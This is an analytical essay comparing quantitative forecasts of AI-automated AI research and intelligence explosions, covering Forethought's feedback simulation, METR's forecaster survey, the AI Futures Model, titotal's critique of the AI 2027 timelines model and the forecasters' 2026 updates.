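In the calibration, f was r × p × k, where p × k is the percentage by which research effort rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. In this simulation, AI does all the research, and the amount of software is defined by how much research labour it can supply. A 1 per cent improvement in software therefore adds 1 per cent to research labour, so p × k equals 1 and f equals r.

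Let λ be the elasticity of discovery to research effort, where effort means labour because compute is fixed. When software doubles, the labour doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate of software by 2^λ. But the remaining problems are harder, which divides the growth rate by 2^β, where β measures how quickly research gets harder. Since r = λ/β, we can replace β with λ/r. Each doubling of software then multiplies its growth rate by

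2^λ/2^(λ/r) = 2^(λ(1 − 1/r)).

The growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. The time needed for each doubling changes by the inverse of the factor by which the growth rate changes. With λ = 1, this is the formula for doubling times in the discussion of Forethought's earlier report. Forethought now uses a median λ of 0.3, which is the elasticity of 0.6 for parallel work multiplied by labour's weight of 0.5. The growth rate therefore changes much more gradually. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 9 per cent longer than the one before, compared with 35 per cent longer when λ = 1.

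The table below uses λ = 0.3 and an initial speed-up of 8, and keeps r constant:

| r | Growth rate after one doubling | After ten doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | × 0.73 | × 0.04 | 22 months |
| 1.2 | × 1.04 | × 1.4 | 3.2 months |
| 3.6 | × 1.16 | × 4.5 | 2.1 months |

After ten doublings, the growth rate at the top of the range is about 100 times the rate at the bottom, even though all three cases started at the same speed. Ten doublings would take 30 months at the recent pace, so the case with r = 0.4 has by then lost nearly all of its initial eightfold advantage. A low r reduces growth more than a high r increases it, because each doubling can multiply the growth rate by at most 2^λ, or 1.23 here, however high r is.

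λ affects how quickly the cases separate, but not whether growth speeds up. At λ = 0.6, ten doublings multiply the growth rate by 0.002, 2 and 20 in the three cases. The simulation draws λ from a log-uniform distribution between 0.15 and 0.6.

The simulation also lowers r by an equal amount with each doubling, so that r reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to the limit, or just under 2 of the median 11 orders of magnitude. If it starts at 3.6, it stays above 1 for 72 per cent of the distance. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that returns might instead hold up until software is very close to the limit, or fall much earlier because the remaining improvements require huge experiments.

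### Results and the inputs behind them

Forethought reports the chance of fitting at least three or ten years of overall AI progress into a shorter period. The last column gives the chance if software kept its initial speed-up throughout, with no feedback and no limits:

| Progress | Period | Simulation | Constant initial speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
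| 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The last column depends only on the range for the initial speed-up. Three years of overall progress is six years of software progress, so fitting it into one year requires an average speed-up of 6. A log-uniform distribution between 2 and 32 puts 60 per cent of its probability above 6. The two results for a one-year period are therefore almost the same with or without the feedback loop. Feedback makes some outcomes faster and others slower, and these effects nearly cancel at these two thresholds. Feedback changes the chance of very rapid bursts much more.

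We can see which input matters most by running the model's equations with three inputs at their medians and changing the fourth. With all four at their medians, software alone produces about 4.4 years of progress in the first year.

| Input changed | Range | Years of progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1 to 11 |
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
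| Distance to limits, in orders of magnitude | 6 to 16 | 3.3 to 5.1 |
| λ | 0.15 to 0.6 | 4.2 to 4.4 |

The return to research contributes most to the spread. The distance to the limit matters little at the median r, because progress slows long before software reaches it. When r is 3.6, however, software almost reaches the limit within a year, so the first year brings about 6, 11 or 16 years of progress, depending on where the limit is.

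The assumed limits also rule out some results in advance. No run can produce ten years of progress if the limit is less than ten years away, as it is in 40 per cent of the draws, and no run can produce more than 16 years. Davidson and Houlden's conclusion that progress won't be 30 times faster over a year without a major paradigm shift therefore follows from the range they chose for the limits.

### Drawing the inputs independently

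The simulation draws all four inputs independently. Davidson and Houlden defend this for r and λ, even though r is defined as λ/β. Their evidence is about r itself, so if λ is high, β must also be high for r to stay the same. Their argument is reasonable, and they expect a more sophisticated method to make little difference.

It does not cover the initial speed-up, which depends on some of the same unknowns. If labour's weight is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the economic formula gives an initial speed-up of 5 instead of 15, and r falls from 1.2 to 0.72. If the weight is 0.7, the speed-up is 45 and r is 1.68. A severe shortage of experimental compute would therefore reduce the initial speed-up and make progress slow down afterwards. The simulation draws the initial speed-up and r separately, so it gives too little probability to the slowest and fastest outcomes.

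### Two variants and the time needed for training

In the main version, training time does not limit how fast software can improve. With r at 3.6 and the other inputs at their medians, software doubles about every 20 minutes at its fastest. Forethought therefore also ran a variant in which training must get faster as progress speeds up. Whenever the pace of progress doubles, researchers use one doubling of software to halve the training time instead of improving the models. The results hardly change, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year is 19 per cent in this variant.

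This variant still has no minimum time per loop, a quantity that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* distinguishes from the time software takes to double. A loop that takes two days and quadruples software has the same doubling time as one that takes a day and doubles it. The effect of a minimum training time therefore depends on how much each loop achieves. If every loop took at least a week and doubled software once, a year would bring at most 52 doublings, or 6.5 years of progress, so the chance of ten years of progress in that year would be zero.

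In the other variant, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before automating it fully. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 per cent, mainly because Davidson and Houlden also changed the inputs. The simulation starts earlier, when software is less advanced, so they raised the median r to 1.7 and moved the limits three orders of magnitude further away. Davidson later explained that this variant would give slower progress if the inputs were unchanged.

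### Objections and replies

Readers' published comments focused on the distance to the limits. One asked why fundamentally better learning algorithms could bring at most a 30-fold gain, rather than 300-fold or 3 million-fold, when known physical limits barely constrain the number. Davidson agreed that this part of the estimate had especially little support. He said it would be fair to use a much wider range, which would make a very dramatic acceleration more likely.

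He disagreed that the paper contained no evidence about how far progress could go. He argued that r might already be below 1, which is a reason to expect a short burst, and that ten orders of magnitude is a lot compared with past gains in machine learning. Another reader replied that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson pointed out that transistors started far behind what evolution had achieved, whereas the simulation extends far beyond it.

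The same reader noticed that the high ends of the listed gains multiply to 14 orders of magnitude, not 12 as the paper had originally stated. Davidson corrected the figure and reran the simulation with an upper limit of 16 orders of magnitude beyond human learning instead of 10. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years rose by about 10 percentage points, and the chance of more than 15 years in four months rose from almost nothing to about 10 per cent. The three-year result is therefore much more reliable than the ten-year one.

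Several readers thought the method was too elaborate for such weak evidence. Davidson answered that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it estimates each input in several ways. Writing out the equations also lets critics substitute their own numbers, as some did. Davidson is right that a vaguer forecast would not have been more accurate. Still, a casual reader could mistake a simulation of guesses for a measurement, as his critics pointed out, and he added more warnings in response.

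Another objection was that the model treats smarter researchers as if they were more numerous, when perhaps no number of average researchers can do what one genius can. Davidson estimates how many extra copies would match a small gain in ability, then applies the same conversion repeatedly. His median inputs imply that a tenfold increase in effective training compute makes research 4 times as fast. When he checked this against other survey data, he got only 2.2 times. He acknowledged that he might have given too much weight to gains in ability, and correcting for this would lower r.

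He also conceded that the treatment of data was one of the model's biggest weaknesses. Past progress relied on a huge supply of text from the internet, and automated researchers could not find another source like it. They would have to create their own training data, and the simulation does not include the resources this would take.

### A simpler calculation from 2026

Davidson also contributed to a newer calculation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). It uses central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. Only one of the three 90 per cent intervals lies entirely above 1. Averaging across the areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. If software initially doubles in 4.5 months, its growth becomes ten times as fast after about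 17 months.

This r of about 1.4 is close to Forethought's median, but λ is nearly five times as high. With the same r and a λ of 0.3, the tenfold increase would take about six years. The higher value is hard to justify because a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery. Economists usually assume that duplicated work keeps λ at or below 1. With λ at 1, the increase would take 23 months.

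The calculation omits limits and shortages of compute and data, which makes it more optimistic about speed than Forethought's. However, it also omits any initial speed-up, and if progress became eight times as fast on the day of full automation, the 17 months would shrink to about two. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing capacity alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more compute to run than today's systems. Even the low end is several hundred times the few thousand researchers that leading companies employ.

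Chan and colleagues raise some familiar doubts about r, such as whether past gains in efficiency depended on growing compute. They add that economists have tested such equations on fields growing by a few per cent a year, and that the equations may fail when growth is much faster.

### Asking forecasters directly

Another approach is to ask people for the probability of a large acceleration without specifying a model. METR (2025) did this in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting world events.

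The experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be at least three times the earlier pace. The median estimate was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

These figures are compatible with Forethought's much higher figure of 57 per cent for a threefold acceleration, because Forethought assumed that AI had already automated all AI research, while METR's participants also had to consider whether this would happen in time. If full automation were the only route to such an acceleration, and led to it 57 per cent of the time, the experts' answer would imply a 35 per cent chance of automation early enough, and the superforecasters' answer would imply a 14 per cent chance.

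The two definitions of threefold progress also differ. METR's question required six years of progress in two, including any from growth in compute. In Forethought's simulation, with every input at its median, software alone produces about 5.7 years of progress in the first two years, and ordinary growth in compute would make up the difference.

METR also asked for forecasts on the condition that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The medians were then 20.5 per cent for the experts and 18 per cent for the superforecasters, and most of the disagreement between the groups disappeared. Another condition, closer to Forethought's starting point, was that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the expert forecasters considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

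These medians are weak evidence because there were only 18 participants, and some appear to have understood the terms differently. Opinions about how soon AI will improve may also have changed since. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. Completing tasks of that length is still far from full automation, and the forecast covers only how soon AI can do them.

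## The AI Futures Model and its sampled trajectories

Forethought's simulation starts on the day AI takes over all AI research, so it cannot be used to estimate when that will happen. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a model of the whole path, from partial help with coding to AI far better than any human researcher. *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) divides the path into three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends when AI also matches the company's best researcher in research taste, the judgement to choose good research directions and experiments and to learn from the results. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers until it reaches superintelligence, where its lead over the best humans at virtually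 all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

### Coding labour, experiments and research taste

The model treats coding as a large set of tasks. AI can do a task once effective compute passes the level which that task requires. The labour that goes into task i is

Gᵢ = human labour + ηᵢ × AI compute,

where ηᵢ is zero until AI can do the task and then grows as models improve. The model combines the tasks with the formula

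coding labour = (average of Gᵢ^−2)^(−1/2).

The exponent of −2 means an elasticity of substitution of one-third, so extra labour on one task does little to make up for a shortage on another.

Suppose AI automates half of the coding tasks and puts 100 times as much labour into each as people did. The human coders move to the other half, doubling the labour on each of those tasks. Coding labour rises to (½ × 2^−2 + ½ × 100^−2)^(−1/2), or 2.8 times its old level. To allow for duplicated work, the model takes roughly the square root of that, 1.7.

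A similar formula then combines coding labour and experimental compute, with an elasticity of about 0.87. If the two have equal weights and compute stays the same, the 1.7 becomes 1.3, so automating half of the coding lets the company run 1.3 times as many experiments. Compute has diminishing returns of its own, so ten times as much counts as only 10^0.65, or about 4.5, times as much.

Research taste determines how much the company gains from each experiment. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much from an experiment as the median researcher. AI moves up the same scale as effective compute grows, and replaces the researchers it surpasses. Research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments, and

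growth rate of software efficiency = research effort × S^−β,

where S is software efficiency and β measures how quickly research gets harder. A shortage of compute limits what more coding can achieve, but better taste raises the value of every experiment, so taste drives most of the third stage.

### Acceleration from taste alone

Let m be the elasticity of taste to effective compute. If nothing but taste improves, a 1 per cent gain in software efficiency raises research effort by m per cent, while harder problems cancel β per cent of it. Progress accelerates if m exceeds β. The return to research in this equation is 1/β, so the feedback factor of the taste loop is

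f = m/β.

Kokotajlo and colleagues call the case where f exceeds 1 a taste-only singularity. They describe the strength of the loop by the ratio of the time each doubling of AI's research uplift takes to the time the previous one took, which is 2^(1/f − 1). Lifland's median values of 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β give an f of 0.79, so each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last.

In 38 per cent of the simulated runs, f is above 1. In 17 per cent, each doubling takes less than 0.7 times as long as the last, which requires an f above about 2. These figures exclude the limits of intelligence and any growth in compute, both of which the full model includes.

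### What the simulations report

With Lifland's parameters, 26 per cent of runs go from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and 43 per cent in less than three years. The median run takes about five years. Some runs are fast even though f is below 1, because compute keeps growing and better coding still helps a little.

The forecasters then adjust these results by hand. Lifland raised the two percentages to 30 and 60, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, to allow for data shortages and undiscovered mistakes. His published forecast therefore combines the simulation with his own judgement, which added 17 percentage points to the probability of a takeoff of under three years.

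Forethought draws all its inputs independently, but the project assumes that if AI gets better at coding quickly, its taste probably improves quickly too. Of the runs in which AI automates coding by 2027 (to the slightly higher standard used in *AI 2027*), 35 per cent have a taste loop stronger than the one in the *AI 2027* model, about twice the share among all runs. Kokotajlo doubts that early automation goes with fast takeoff. He suggests that if automation comes late, the compute accumulated by then could make takeoff extremely fast.

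The date of the Automated Coder and the speed of progress after it depend on different parameters. The speed depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves with effective compute. It is also very uncertain how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research, with a 90 per cent range of 2 to 201 times.

In the December version, the date depended most on the time horizon, which is the length of task that AI completes with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. The horizon has grown exponentially, but the forecasters expected each doubling to take less time than the one before. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, points out that changing this one assumption could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo's own check found a smaller effect. Constant doubling times delayed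 his date by five years, to 2034, or only to 2030 if he used the faster doubling of recent years.

### titotal's critique of the earlier model

The same parameter had already caused a dispute over the model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. In about 40 to 45 per cent of that model's runs, the time horizon started at 15 minutes, took 4.5 months to double, and then needed 10 per cent less time for each further doubling. A computational physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked out what this implies. The time for n doublings is a geometric series,

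4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

However large n is, the total cannot exceed 45 months. The horizon then becomes infinite, whatever its starting value.

Lifland thought an AI would need a horizon of ten years to be a superhuman coder, the milestone in that model. If a year is 2,000 working hours, getting there from 15 minutes takes 16.3 doublings, or 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, takes 52 doublings but only eight months longer. With a constant doubling time, the difference would be more than 13 years. When a reader tried 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because other runs used slower curves.

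One can defend the curve as an approximation near today's horizon, since nobody would have chosen it for an AI that could only do nanosecond tasks. But how fast it approaches infinity was a guess, and the original model used a single fixed value for it. The 37 months would become 51 if each doubling took 5 per cent less time than the last, and 28 if each took 15 per cent less.

titotal also fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points. Both had three parameters and fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other a horizon of a few months. Running the model's research speed-ups backwards exposed another problem. They implied that research in 2022 went at 0.6 times the baseline pace, against 1.1 times at the start of the forecast, while one of the forecasters had himself estimated that AI made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 per cent faster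 over that period.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts some of these points and rejects most of the rest. A bug largely caused the failed backward run, and fixing it moved the median for a superhuman coder by nine months. That fix, together with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few from the project itself, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 per cent.

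It kept the faster-than-exponential curve and said the curve should have been given more weight. Its main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so if such an AI is possible, the curve must reach infinity at some finite level of effective compute. It adds that long tasks have more skills in common than short ones, so later doublings should be easier. The first argument is sound if the horizon measures AI against people, as the project intends. But it doesn't show that the curve has already begun to bend, or how sharply it will, and the forecast for the next few years depends on both.

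The project also argued that people have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. This is reasonable, though it is a stronger reason to publish a model than to believe a particular date.

### From *AI 2027* to April 2026

The December model differed from its predecessor by much more than the bug fix. With every parameter at Lifland's median, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Kokotajlo and colleagues divide the five years roughly as follows:

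| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experimental compute becomes an input to research | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of this came from new data, which showed the 80 per cent time horizon growing more slowly than the earlier model predicted. Most of the rest came from changes to the equations. The earlier model assumed, without its makers noticing, that exponential progress in software never gets harder to sustain.

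The next change, in April 2026, moved the forecasts earlier instead. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had released a new version of its time horizon measurements and tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Lifland cut his estimate of the current doubling time to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo cut his from 5.5 months to 4, which takes 15 months off the time needed for ten doublings.

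Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), or about six months at his new doubling time. Both time reductions are smaller in the model, where later doublings take less time. Lifland's median moved about as far, although the update lists no such change to his required time horizon. The April change therefore seems to come more from data than from assumptions, unlike the one in December.

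### Extrapolating the excess over 1

By August 2026 the forecasters wanted to rely less on time horizons. Kokotajlo had wondered whether an Automated Coder would need a horizon of one month or 100 years. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, which would take more than three years at his April doubling time.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to estimate when AI will reach that level. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates the coding uplift of software engineers at AI companies. They assume that the uplift's excess over 1, the part that AI contributes, grows exponentially.

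Their simple version has three parameters. Kokotajlo's medians are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The waiting time is

doubling time × log₂(required excess/current excess) = 5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months,

which gives a date around May 2028.

An error in the doubling time compounds. Over 24 months, the excess grows 64-fold if it doubles every 4 months (2⁶), 28-fold at 5 months and only 11-fold at 7 months. Starting from an uplift of 2, the final uplift would be 65, 29 or 12. An error in today's excess passes through only in proportion. If the excess is really 0.5, every later excess is half as large, and the forecast slips by one doubling time. The table gives the wait in months for an uplift of 20:

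| Uplift today | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 36 | 44 | 62 |
| 1.5 | 21 | 26 | 37 |
| 2 | 17 | 21 | 30 |
| 4 | 11 | 13 | 19 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound. It is the low end of the 1.04 to 1.2 range that METR found in the later trial, where many developers avoided working without AI. The figure of 4 comes from the April survey of Anthropic's staff. Changing the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months at a 5-month doubling time. This small effect is the method's main advantage over time horizons, where disagreement about the required threshold alone could move the date by years.

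The doubling time is hard to estimate. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The model behind the later figure was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to other researchers who thought growth was slower.

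Lifland and colleagues argue that employees' tendency to overestimate their uplift matters little unless it has been growing. That is true if people always exaggerate the excess over 1 by the same factor. But the earlier uplift estimate of 1.25 exceeds 1 by only 0.25, so a small error in the estimate changes the excess a lot. If the true earlier uplift was 1.5, the excess grew 6-fold, and the corrected doubling time rises from 3.5 to 4.9 months. If it was 1.1, the excess grew 30-fold, and the doubling time falls to 2.6 months.

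Newer surveys fit the faster end of the range. Staff reported a twelvefold uplift in October, up from fourfold in April, so the reported excess doubled about every three months. If the twelvefold figure were accurate, the Automated Coder would be less than one doubling away, which is another reason to doubt these surveys.

There is also a theoretical reason to extrapolate the excess. Suppose AI does a share A of the work in negligible time. By Amdahl's law, the uplift is 1/(1 − A), and the excess is A/(1 − A). METR's simpler model assumes that A follows an S-shaped logistic curve as the logarithm of effective compute, E, increases. For such a curve,

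A/(1 − A) = (E/E½)^v,

where E½ is the effective compute at which AI does half of the work, and v measures how quickly better models automate more of it. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the excess doubles at regular intervals.

In Kwa's inputs, software efficiency grows 5-fold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, with 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. These imply a doubling time of 5 to 14 months, so Kokotajlo's figure of 5 months is at the fast end. With a 14-month doubling time, the 21-month wait becomes almost five years. In the full AI Futures Model, the logistic curve instead levels off above 100 per cent, which lets AI eventually do every coding task. It also makes the excess grow faster than exponentially as full automation approaches.

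### Other changes in August

The August forecasts were only slightly earlier than those of April, even though much of the method had changed. Kokotajlo found it striking that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him about the same date. He had chosen the parameters without calculating the results first, which makes the agreement more meaningful. But he chose all of them himself and had a settled view of the pace of progress, and he and his co-authors concede in the update that their existing views may have biased them. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

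As another check, the forecasters compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario and found that progress had been 70 to 90 per cent as fast. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent it would arrive in early 2028.

Two of the August changes came from assumptions rather than data. The model now includes the time needed to retrain an AI before it can benefit from better methods, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasts also now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed slowdown would not count against them. The group had previously been unclear about this.

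Lifland also raised two parameters for research taste, citing an unpublished evaluation by a new organisation, P-Zero Research. One is the taste slope, which measures how quickly AI's taste improves. The other is how much more a top researcher gets from each experiment than a median one. In the model's equations, m is proportional to the slope and to the logarithm of the second parameter. If everything else stays at the December values, the forecasters' medians give these results:

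| Forecaster | Taste slope | Top researcher compared with median | f | Time for each doubling of uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.79 | 20% longer than the last |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 0.91 | 7% longer |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 1.13 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 1.19 | 11% shorter |

Three people who built the same model and discuss the same evidence have estimates on both sides of the threshold. The differences between those estimates are small compared with the uncertainty in the parameters.

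By 24 November 2026, the AI Futures Project had published no newer forecast on its blog.

### Thirty-three parameters or three

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Kwa's simpler version has 8. He wrote it in about 15 hours, left out time horizons and research taste, and assumed that AI never automates all of the work. His median date for automating 99 per cent of AI research is 2032. The date depends most on how quickly research gets harder and how quickly better models automate more of it. He concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification.

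He also expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or somebody slows it down. This claim is too strong even by his own analysis, because values of 1/v above 3.6 push the date to 2036, and his range extends to 4.2.

The larger model gives little more information about the date of the Automated Coder than a simple calculation with three parameters. But unlike the small models, it connects that date to what happens afterwards. Kwa's version does not model research taste separately, so it would miss a takeoff driven by taste. The larger model can also estimate the effect of a policy that limits compute, or of a longer training run.

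But a large model is harder to check. Even the *AI 2027* model, with only about 300 lines of code, contained a bug that its makers missed until titotal pointed it out. Until August, the current model wrongly assumed that today's progress is as fast as it would be without AI, which made its forecasts too early once AI began to help noticeably. Testing the model on the past can't replace inspecting it, because AI automated very little research before 2025, as METR notes of the simpler model.

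The forecasters know this and allow for it. Halstead's August results from the model gave a 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. He thought this overconfident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 per cent. He also capped the length of the takeoff at two, five or ten years in three-quarters of the runs, because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production. In a quarter of the runs he set a minimum of six months, in case the model misses bottlenecks.
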